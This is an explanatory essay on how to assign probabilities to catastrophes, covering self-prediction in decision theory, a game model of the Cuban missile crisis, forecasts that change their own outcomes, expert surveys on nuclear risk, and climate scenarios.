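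A government that knows its neighbour can avoid the error by looking only at countries in its own position. This is harder when the decision maker cannot observe the common cause. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Leaving the thousand is strong evidence that the million is in the closed box, but does not cause it to be there. Skyrms (1990) reports in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that such examples convinced Jeffrey that the best act is not always the one with the highest expected value by his formula. In a later chapter called *Decision*, Jeffrey looked for what distinguishes a person who sees one event as promoting another from one who sees both as effects of something else.

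Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, but the disarmament argument does not depend on the answer. The government needs to know how likely war would be as a result of each choice, which may differ from how often war has accompanied that choice.

### Whether a leader can predict her own decision

Suppose a leader accepts that the probability of war is 10% if she arms and 50% if she does not, but has not yet decided whether to arm. If she puts the overall probability of war at 18%, she implies an 80% probability that she will arm, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. Some philosophers think she cannot have a probability for her own choice while she is still making it. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, summed up this view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

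Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak thesis, a person choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. The strong thesis also covers every event whose probability depends on her choice, because anyone who knows the overall probability of war and the two conditional ones can work backwards:

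P(arm) = [P(war) − P(war | disarm)] / [P(war | arm) − P(war | disarm)].

With the leader's figures, this is (18 − 50) / (10 − 50), or 80%. If she can't assign that 80% probability, she can't assign the 18% either. This is the most rigorous form of the objection that a risk has no probability if it depends on choices not yet made.

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong thesis from betting:

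1. To have a probability for something is to have a rate at which one would bet on it. Someone with a probability of 50% thinks 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar.
2. Whether a person should bet on her own act depends on how much she would gain, and not on the rate.
3. So she has no betting rate for her own acts, and no probability for them.

The leader values arming at 81 and disarming at 55. If someone offers her a ticket that costs 30 and pays 60 if she disarms, she can buy it, disarm, and end up with 85, so she should accept. If the ticket costs 10 and pays 20, the rate is still 50%, but she should refuse because buying it and disarming would bring her only 65.

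Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act is not the same as deciding to perform it, so the leader should buy the first ticket only if she is certain that she would then disarm. Spohn could reply that she is certain of her own rationality. But if she can also work out what is rational, she is already certain what she will do, which even the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz then repairs the argument for Spohn by pointing out that the offer of a large enough bet changes how likely she is to disarm, so her response cannot reveal how likely she was to disarm before the offer. He accepts this, but concludes that the first premise is wrong, because a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and bets are an imperfect way to find out. Similarly, a hot thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water when measuring it, but the water still had a temperature beforehand.

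Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would give the leader no new reason to arm or disarm. She agrees in advance to buy or sell the ticket, whichever the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. If she judges each offer by its worst expected result, she will accept only when the price divided by the payout equals her probability. He admits that people are rarely this uncertain about what someone will ask of them, so the method would seldom work in practice.

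Levi's argument is different:

1. If a person is certain that she will not do something, it is not open to her as a choice.
2. If she has probabilities for her options, an option that is worse by her own standards must have a probability of zero.
3. So only the best options would be open to her, and a principle telling her to choose one of them would rule out nothing.
4. Principles of rational choice must be able to rule out something that is open, so she has no such probabilities.

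The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Levi supports it by treating the act and the bet as one package. The leader could arm and also buy a ticket that pays if she arms, and she would lose nothing even if the ticket cost as much as it paid. Anyone willing to pay that much for a ticket seems to be certain of winning. Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to take a package without being willing to take each part of it. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he will not want to accelerate. The reply seems sound, because a leader who doubts that she will arm has good reason to refuse a ticket that could lose her money but never make her any. Levi's response, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the slogan but rejects Rabinowicz's weak thesis as false.

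Spohn's simplest argument is that a leader's probabilities for her own acts don't affect her choice. She chooses the act she likes best, however probable it was that she would choose it. Spohn has suggested that this is why the thesis is so intuitively plausible. Rabinowicz, however, sees no reason to give up a harmless probability. If the leader had good evidence yesterday that she would arm, she has learned nothing overnight that undermines it. The probability can also save time, since she need not plan in detail for an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. And it can affect the choice itself. In the standard puzzle "Death in Damascus", a man knows that Death will look for him in whichever of two cities he is predicted to visit. The more he inclines towards Damascus, the more he expects to meet Death there and the better Aleppo looks, until he inclines towards Aleppo and the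 same thing happens in reverse. This is hard to describe without giving him probabilities for his own acts.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), likewise rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many uses for such probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a deliberating person can have them but need not match them to her past behaviour, because she will decide what she does. Liu and Price, however, defend the thesis by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. The leader answers the question "will I arm?" by considering whether to arm, and has no separate way to find out.

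The critics are more convincing on whether such probabilities are possible, mainly because the thesis depends so heavily on defining probability through bets. The thesis is more persuasive as advice. A leader who treats her 80% probability of arming as a reason to arm, or tells her staff that the risk is 18% and there is little to be done, has confused a forecast of her decision with the decision. To choose well, she needs the conditional probabilities of 10% and 50%, and the strong thesis lets her keep both because it applies only to unconditional probabilities.

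#### Humanity as the decision maker

The thesis concerns a person's own current options, whereas people who object to a single number for catastrophe often say that the outcome depends on what "we" choose. Levi allows a person to give probabilities to other people's choices and to her own later choices. An outside analyst can therefore forecast the leader's decision even if the leader cannot. Amanda Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers the claim that outsiders, too, may not always be able to predict a free agent's act, even if they have full information about her and she does not choose at random. But an observer who can't say which act she will choose may still think one of them more likely.

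Nobody occupies the leader's position for humanity as a whole, because eight billion people do not deliberate together and then choose. Each person can treat nearly all of the others' choices as things to predict. Committees come closest to choosing collectively. On 20 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers favoured a blockade over an air strike by 11 to 6 in a straw vote. Although they were deliberating together, any one of them could have estimated the result beforehand, leaving only his own vote open. The thesis therefore gives no reason to reject a single probability of nuclear war or human extinction when the person stating it has little influence over the outcome.

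### How much of the risk each person can move

Suppose two rival nuclear states will each adopt either a cautious or an aggressive policy for the next decade. The probability of war is 1% if both are cautious, 6% if only one is, and 12% if neither is. An observer thinks that each state is equally likely to choose either policy, independently of the other. Her overall probability of war is 0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% + 0.25 × 12%, or 6.25%. How far the risk can move depends on who is deciding:

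| Decision maker | Lowest probability of war | Highest probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen of one state | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| One head of state | 3.5% | 9% |
| Both heads of state acting together | 1% | 12% |

The citizen's figures are rounded. If her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election between a cautious candidate and an aggressive one, voting changes the risk by about one in 180 million. She can ignore that change when planning her own life and treat 6.25% as fixed. It may still matter when she decides whether to vote, because if a war would kill 100 million people, the change would equal about half a life on average.

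A head of state chooses her own policy but is uncertain about her rival's, so the risk ranges from 3.5% to 9% depending on which policy she chooses. The two leaders together can change the risk by a factor of twelve if each can rely on the other. The citizen, the leader and the coalition don't disagree, because all of these figures come from one set of assumptions about the same war.

The table assumes that a head of state controls her own side, which may not be true. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, describe the Cuban missile crisis as a contest between two coalitions whose members had different aims and information. Following the political scientist Graham Allison's 1971 account, they report that Kennedy's civilian advisers wanted a gentle blockade close to Cuba, but the Navy mostly followed its standard procedures despite explicit instructions from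 McNamara. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the crisis. Khrushchev depended on the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's top committee, which dismissed him two years later with the Cuban adventure as one of the main charges. Such leaders have less influence over the risk than their formal powers suggest, and they can increase it unintentionally by giving orders that subordinates carry out in their own way.

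### Brinkmanship

In brinkmanship, a leader uses this lack of control to put pressure on an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. But a leader can credibly create a risk of war and offer to stop if the opponent gives way. Schelling (1980), in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* first published in 1960, calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He later compared the two sides to climbers tied together near a cliff edge. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but "one can credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink".

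The risk has to be large enough to make the opponent back down and small enough for the threatener to accept. Suppose that each side gains 1 by winning the dispute, loses 1 by backing down, and loses 10 in a nuclear war. An opponent who defies a threat with a risk r of war gains 1 if there is no war and loses 10 if there is, so he should back down if r is above 2/11, or about 18%. But the threatener doesn't know how much the opponent would really lose. If she thinks that half of all opponents would defy her anyway, and that she would then have to back down if war did not come first, the threat is worth making only if r is below 2/9, or about 22%. So she has to keep the risk between 18% and 22%. If 60% of opponents would defy her, her limit falls to about 15%, which is below the 18% needed to make the opponent back down.

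Hardly anyone could control a risk so precisely. The leader must choose the level of danger but leave the outcome to chance, since a danger she could cancel at the last moment would frighten nobody. She must also be able to remove the danger quickly if the opponent gives way, or he gains nothing by giving way. Dixit and colleagues think this may have been a problem for Kennedy. General LeMay of the Air Force still wanted to attack Cuba even after the Soviets had agreed to withdraw.

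#### A model of the thirteen days

Dixit and colleagues model this idea as a game with thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October 1962. Each day, each side either concedes or defies the other. If only one concedes, it loses L and the other gains W. If both concede, neither gains or loses anything. If both defy, a catastrophe happens with a probability set for that day. Each side loses its own C if the catastrophe happens, and the game goes on to the next day if it doesn't. Each side knows W, L and its own C, but knows only that the other's C lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The researchers set W and L at 1, so a leader with a C below 1 would rather have the catastrophe than concede, and each side has a 10% chance of having such a leader.

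In equilibrium, each day has a threshold, and any leader whose C is above it concedes. On the last day, when catastrophe is certain if neither side concedes, the threshold is 1 + q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that the other side concedes that day. If q is 16%, the threshold is 1.19. Earlier thresholds can be found by working backwards, since a leader exactly at the threshold is indifferent between conceding that day and waiting until the next.

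| Date in October | Risk of catastrophe if neither side concedes | Threshold for conceding | Chance that each side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 1.5% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 14% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 18% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 23% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 21% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 16% |

The chance of a concession falls in the last two days, although the danger is rising, because by then only the toughest leaders remain. Dixit and colleagues infer that both real leaders were tough. The Presidium had decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, but it kept looking for better terms. Even a decision to concede on that day would imply a C of only about 4.3. Alternatively, the leaders may not have realised how large the daily risks were. At the time, Daniel Ellsberg put the risk of war at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He was astonished by his seniors'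 much higher figures, but later concluded that they were right. As a junior participant, he had not known how far the leaders were losing control, and the leaders realised it only very late.

The headline result is that catastrophe had a probability of nearly 60% over the whole crisis, but adding up the model's probabilities for all thirteen days gives about 16%. *We Haven't Got But One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives a figure "as high as 60%". In the model, the first seven days add about 13 percentage points. The last six can add at most 19, because a catastrophe after 22 October requires both leaders to have a C below 4.33, which has a probability of 43% for each and 19% for both. In calculating how likely the game is to reach each date, the published running total appears to allow only for concessions on the previous day and to ignore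 earlier ones.

A figure close to 60% does apply to a different question. If both sides are still defiant on the morning of 27 October, the model gives a 57% chance of catastrophe by the end of the next day. So an observer who knew nothing about either leader should have put the chance at 16% on 16 October, and raised it to 57% after watching both hold out for eleven days. Starting the game on 22 October would be more realistic, because the Soviets did not know that Kennedy had found the missiles until his speech that evening. With the same daily risks, the later start lowers the total only slightly, to about 14%.

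All of these results depend on daily risks that Dixit and colleagues describe as informed guesses. They report that varying the maximum C between 5 and 20 made little difference. But they chose the middle of the series to agree with Kennedy's own odds, so the model can't confirm those odds. The 100% risk on the last day is correct only if the United States would certainly have attacked and nuclear war would certainly have followed. The ranges used earlier for Kennedy's decision and for the effect of an attack give a combined probability of between 4% and 42%. However, lower daily risks would not reduce the total risk in proportion, because leaders who face less danger hold out for longer.

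Frank Zagare, in *A game-theoretic history of the Cuban missile crisis*, objects more broadly that Schelling's explanation conflicts with the consensus view of what happened. Much of the evidence in Dixit and colleagues' own narrative supports him. In the second week Kennedy consistently preferred the mildest options his advisers discussed, and Moscow ordered the ships carrying its most sensitive cargo to stop or turn back. Neither leader was trying to raise the risk by then. The model is consistent with this, because its players never set the daily risk and can only decide whether to remain exposed to it. But that means it describes two leaders trapped in a dangerous situation better than it describes brinkmanship as Schelling defined it. The blockade fits Schelling's account more closely, since Kennedy began it knowing that he could not fully control what followed.

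## Forecasts that change behaviour, and forecasts conditional on policy

Publishing a forecast can change the probability it describes, for example when an estimate of the risk of war frightens a government into negotiating.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumour of insolvency makes depositors rush to withdraw their savings. He used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. Another of his examples is a pair of nations that think war between them is inevitable and answer each other's "defensive" preparations until war comes. More broadly, a forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Astronomical forecasts have neither effect, since predicting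 the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Merton mentioned the self-defeating case only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", but he had already considered how published predictions upset expectations in a 1936 paper, as Mica (2015) notes in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*.

### Whether any published number can be accurate

The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the first formal answers to 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or towards the underdog. All three accepted that a published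 forecast changes the outcome, and asked whether some forecast would still come true after people reacted to it.

Let q be the published probability of a disaster, and R(q) the probability of the disaster once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if R(q) = q. Suppose that

R(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q,

so that a more alarming forecast produces more precautions. A forecaster who ignores the reaction might publish 60%, and the precautions would then cut the risk to 30%. If she published 30% instead, people would relax and the risk would be 45%. But if she publishes 40%, the risk is 0.6 − 0.2, or 40%, and her forecast is accurate.

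If R(q) is the risk when the forecast is q, and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the risk jump, then R(q) = q for at least one forecast. R(q) − q is at least zero when q is 0 and at most zero when q is 1, so by continuity it must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1.

Suppose a government takes emergency measures if the published risk reaches 30%, and otherwise does nothing. The actual risk is 10% with the measures and 80% without them. Any forecast below 30% is then too low and any other forecast is too high, so no published number is accurate, even though the forecaster understands the situation perfectly.

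The frequency of such jumps is disputed. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's objection that social reactions are rarely continuous, so the 1954 result rarely applies. But a forecaster seldom knows exactly where a government's threshold lies. If she thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 35%, her probability of disaster falls steadily as q rises through that range, and publishing about 32% is accurate. This only partly supports the result, because she would have to hit the accurate figure almost exactly. Publishing 33%, for example, would lower the risk to 24%.

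R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster would also have to know how far people will believe her, so an accurate number might exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, shows that even in well-behaved model economies there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless forecasters use a very narrow class of data. A forecaster can sometimes approach the accurate number by trial and error. With the first formula, if she starts at 60% and keeps publishing the risk that her last forecast produced, her next forecasts are 30%, 45%, 37.5% and about 41%, and they gradually approach 40%. If people reacted more than twice as strongly, her forecasts would swing further from the accurate number each time.

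Self-fulfilling forecasts raise the opposite difficulty, since several different numbers can be accurate. Suppose Merton's bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published risk is below 20%, and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 2% and 95% would both be correct, and accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. Palacio-Vera explains the difference by how people respond to each other. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. (Some people worry that AI systems could similarly learn to behave as published predictions about AI describe.)

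These effects also weaken the usual case for scoring forecasters. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster does best by reporting her real credence, but only if her report doesn't affect the event. If the risk is R(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q when she reports q, her expected penalty is 0.6 − 1.7q + 2q², which is lowest at 42.5%. The risk would then be about 39%, so she scores best by exaggerating slightly, because this makes the outcome a little more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests holding the outcome's probability fixed while the forecaster looks for the best report, then updating that probability and repeating. It also finds that a prediction market's forecasts are close to accurate if each trader has little influence.

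A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about her score has a stronger reason to exaggerate, because publishing 60% results in a 30% risk, while publishing the accurate forecast results in a 40% risk. She can probably exaggerate only a few times before people stop believing her.

### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters may be too gloomy without meaning to exaggerate. Stefan Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. He thinks this is partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and partly because people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what they would bet on, while a warning is what they expect to happen unless somebody acts.

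A bias towards underestimating the chance of a response could make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 50% probability without a serious response and a 5% probability with one. A forecaster who thinks a response is only 20% likely will give the disaster a 41% probability. If a response is actually 80% likely, the correct probability is 14%.

Schubert also sees why someone might prefer a prediction to a conditional warning. People already expect some action, so a high probability of disaster that allows for it is more frightening than "disaster will follow if nobody acts", which makes it more likely to defeat itself. An optimistic prediction can also defeat itself, so he does not conclude that people should relax about existential risk.

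#### The year 2000 and the ozone layer

Schubert's examples include the year-2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, put the chance of a resulting global recession at 70%. Businesses and governments spent heavily on repairs, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion in the United States alone. The new year brought only scattered faults. In one of the worst, discovered months later, a hospital computer in Sheffield had miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women had received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

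Yardeni may have underestimated the repairs, as Schubert's theory suggests, or he may have overestimated the fault. Comparing countries that prepared thoroughly with those that did not should help show which. Italy and Russia started late and did much less, yet had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the work had been unnecessary, because many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that the less prepared countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. The episode therefore fits the claim that alarmed forecasters were too pessimistic, but it is much weaker evidence that they forgot people would respond.

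The ozone layer is a better test because chemists can calculate what further emissions would have done. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the stratospheric ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to phase them out. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues simulated a world without such limits, where production grew by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, whereas the real ozone layer is slowly recovering.

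A forecast of severe ozone loss would have been right about a world without the Montreal Protocol but wrong about what happened. The simulation of that world probably overstates what the Protocol achieved, because it assumes that governments would have done nothing for decades while the damage grew. Scientists also sometimes underestimated the loss. In 1984 the US National Research Council put the eventual loss at only 2 to 4%, and a year later British researchers reported a hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

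#### Disasters that people saw coming

Warnings do not always work. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, and more than a thousand people died. In October 1985, Colombian geologists published a map showing the town of Armero in the path of mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz. The volcano erupted five weeks later, and mudflows killed more than 20,000 people.

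One reader offered the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples to Schubert's argument. Schubert replied that he had never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, only that they do so as often as forecasters expect. A case counts against him only if a forecaster predicted an adequate response that never came. The reader's account of 2008 comes closest, since he describes traders who took risks because they trusted the authorities to prevent a crisis. The warnings about New Orleans and Armero show only that experts can identify a danger without getting others to deal with it.

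Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- the disaster arrives too fast for people to react;
- people cannot easily see whether it is coming;
- voters care more about other problems;
- conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will pay;
- the technical problem is harder than it first seemed.

Ozone depletion was relatively easy to address because the damage built up slowly, instruments could measure it, and the few companies that made most of the gases found substitutes. A nuclear crisis is harder to address because it can develop within days between governments that distrust each other. Schubert suspects that forecasters distinguish too little between such cases. If so, they would be too optimistic about some dangers even if they are too pessimistic on average.

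It is still uncertain whether such predictions and warnings are too pessimistic on average. Another reader observed that a proper test would need a representative sample of them, and neither side offers one. Both sides chose their examples after the outcomes were known. The sample would also have to record what each forecaster meant. For instance, a reader complained that people remember Thomas Malthus as predicting that the world would run out of food, when he had said only what would follow if population grew without limit.

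### What nuclear experts expect under different policies

A forecaster who faces the government with the 30% threshold can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, 80% without emergency measures and 10% with them. Both stay accurate whatever the government decides. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a Substack essay, recommends this for climate change, pandemics and AI. It suggests that climate scientists sound gloomier in the media than in their papers because they fear that a forecast that allows for people's response would weaken that response. Stating the condition lets them issue the warning and the prediction together. The essay also suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from forecasters who assume different amounts of regulation and safety work without saying so.

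The largest survey of this kind on nuclear weapons comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 110 experts for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, each with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They added 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024. A separate sample of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

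The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the public 10%. If the risk were constant, the expert and superforecaster figures would mean about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. None of these figures can be compared directly with most estimates of the risk of nuclear war, since a nuclear war could kill far fewer people.

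Participants then estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the risk, and how likely governments were to adopt it if they decided within about three years:

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
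| Reviews by each nuclear state of how accidents or false alarms could lead to nuclear use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a pause on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
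| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

The cuts are proportions of each person's own estimate. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' figures would combine to a cut of about 65%, more than the 50% they gave, perhaps because they expect some policies to address the same dangers. The superforecasters' figures would combine to 36%, less than their 42%. But the medians for different questions may come from different people, so this does not show that any individual was inconsistent.

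Someone who shared all the experts' medians would put the overall risk at 5%, the risk with a communications network at 3.75%, and the chance of the network being built at 15%. Together these imply a risk of about 5.2% without the network, so the overall figure is close to a forecast for a world that never builds it. A reader who thinks the experts underrate governments, as Schubert might, can recalculate the overall risk with a higher chance of the network being built. If that chance is 60%, the overall risk falls to about 4.3%.

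The conditional figures also help to decide how to spend money. The median expert thought that giving $500 million to a non-profit organisation to promote the network would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, and that the network would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying the two effects gives a 0.085-point reduction in risk. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, that is an expected 8,500 lives saved, at about $59,000 per life. The superforecasters' median estimates were an 8-point gain in adoption and a 0.1-point cut in risk, which gives 800 lives at about $625,000 each. The two groups' estimates of the grant's value differ by a factor of ten, mainly because the superforecasters start from a much lower risk.

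Such calculations can't be better than the judgements behind them. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives a more extreme example. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London within a month, and their highest estimate was about four million times their lowest. Williams and colleagues can't check their main forecasts until 2045 unless a catastrophe happens first, so they also scored participants on how well they predicted the experts' median answer. In some other studies this has worked about as well as scoring against real outcomes, but it could reward people for correctly predicting a consensus that is wrong.

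### When a condition is not a cause

Williams and colleagues asked how events, as well as policies, would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 a 25% probability and thought it would multiply the risk by 2.3. An accidental nuclear explosion would leave the median estimate unchanged. About 15% of participants would lower their estimate after such an accident, and some explained that it could frighten governments into reducing the danger.

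The figures for events and policies mean different things. Participants said how their forecast would change if they learned that an event was going to happen. For a policy, Williams and colleagues asked them to count only its effects and ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. For example, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia could lower the risk by limiting weapons, but signing it would also be a sign that relations had already improved. Counting both would overstate the agreement's effect on the risk.

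The error can also go the other way. Just as arming can look dangerous because countries with hostile neighbours arm more often, a useful treaty can look harmful. Imagine 2,000 decades in the history of many pairs of rival states. Relations are tense in half of them and calm in the other half, and frightened governments sign treaties more often than relaxed ones:

| Relations | Treaty | Decades | Wars | Frequency of war |
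|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Signed | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Tense | Not signed | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Calm | Signed | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Calm | Not signed | 800 | 16 | 2% |

If the treaty is the only relevant difference between decades with the same kind of relations, it lowers the risk from 15% to 10% in tense decades and from 2% to 1% in calm ones. But overall, war follows in 8.2% of the 1,000 decades with a treaty and 4.6% of the 1,000 without one. The treaty looks harmful because 80% of the decades with a treaty were already tense, compared with 20% of those without.

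A forecaster who knows only that a pair of rivals has signed the treaty should put the chance of war at 8.2%, and that forecast would score well. To find the treaty's overall effect, an analyst must average the results for tense and calm decades. War would follow in 5.5% of decades if every pair signed and in 8.5% if none did.

The same problem arises when someone uses a prediction market to choose a policy. If traders can bet on war given a treaty, and know nothing about relations at the time of signing, the price should settle near 8.2%. The organiser could instead ask for separate forecasts for tense and calm relations, or ask people directly for the treaty's effect, as Williams and colleagues did. The direct question is simpler, but it relies on forecasters to separate the treaty's effect on the risk of war from what its signing indicates about relations.

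### Scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers have tried a different remedy, describing several futures without saying how likely each one is. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. None included new climate policies, but they varied in population, economic growth and technology. Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

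Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May 2001, that governments cannot judge how serious a danger is from a range alone. He argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own, and many would treat the scenarios as equally likely. That rule is ambiguous, because the scenarios formed four families, and the one with the fastest economic growth contained 17 of the 40 scenarios and three of the six that the IPCC used as illustrations. That family's probability is therefore 25%, 42.5% or 50%, depending on whether the reader gives equal weight to families, scenarios or illustrations.

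Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities in natural science come from repeated measurements, whereas society's future happens only once. Each scenario is a long chain of "if … then" assumptions, which people cannot combine freely because some, such as low birth rates and high infant mortality, do not usually occur together. They feared that experts' probabilities would hide uncertainty behind invented precision.

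Their point about mixing is a good objection to careless calculation, but an analyst can address it by giving unlikely combinations a low probability. The argument from repeated measurements is too broad, since it would also rule out any probability of nuclear war. A better defence of their position is that governments, the IPCC's main readers, can change emissions. For governments, as for the leader deciding whether to arm, the forecast is partly about their own decisions.

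Readers who cannot change emissions need to know how likely each level of emissions is. Suppose a city engineer can spend $10 million on a sea wall that would prevent a flood costing $100 million. Without the wall, the flood has a 2% chance if global emissions are low and a 30% chance if they are high. The wall is worth its price if high emissions are more than about 29% likely. She doesn't need an exact probability, but building the wall or not building it implies a judgement about whether the probability is above that threshold.

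Readers soon did what Schneider had predicted. Later in July 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely in *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming*, and calculated a 90% probability that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. In the next decade researchers adopted a new set of scenarios, and many studies presented the highest, RCP8.5, as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. The scenario required a large expansion of coal, while renewable energy had become much cheaper. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that it closely matched total emissions since 2005 and was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. However, fifteen years of agreement is weak support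 for the scenario's later decades, because the scenarios had not yet diverged much.

RCP8.5 looks partly like a self-defeating forecast, since alarm about warming helped bring about the policies and investment that made clean energy cheaper. But critics also argue that its assumptions about coal were unrealistic from the start, so its failure is not a clear example of sleepwalk bias.

The IPCC's 2021 report still attached no probabilities to its scenarios as a set, though it described the likelihood of the highest ones as low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the latest set for the next round of climate modelling, went further. They judged emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor no longer plausible and left them out, without giving a probability. The IPCC does give probabilities for how the climate would respond to each scenario. On a middle path, for example, it considers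 warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by the end of the century "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%. These forecasts are conditional on what people emit, so the engineer still has to judge for herself whether high emissions are more than 29% likely.

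## When an effort to remove a danger brings it about

Some policies raise the risk they are meant to lower. A safety device or a test can cause an accident, and research meant to protect people can release the hazard it studies. Extra safeguards can create new ways to fail or make people careless. A government can start a war by striking first to prevent one. Such stories are memorable because they are ironic, so the evidence that the protective effort was the cause deserves scrutiny in each case.

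### Safety devices and safety tests

Fermi 1 was a sodium-cooled breeder reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1959 its builders lined a cone below the core with zirconium plates to limit the damage if the core ever melted. By 5 October 1966 a piece of the lining had broken off. It cut the flow of sodium to two fuel assemblies by 97%, according to Touran (2022), and they partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi* reports no abnormal release of radioactivity and a restart three years and nine months later.

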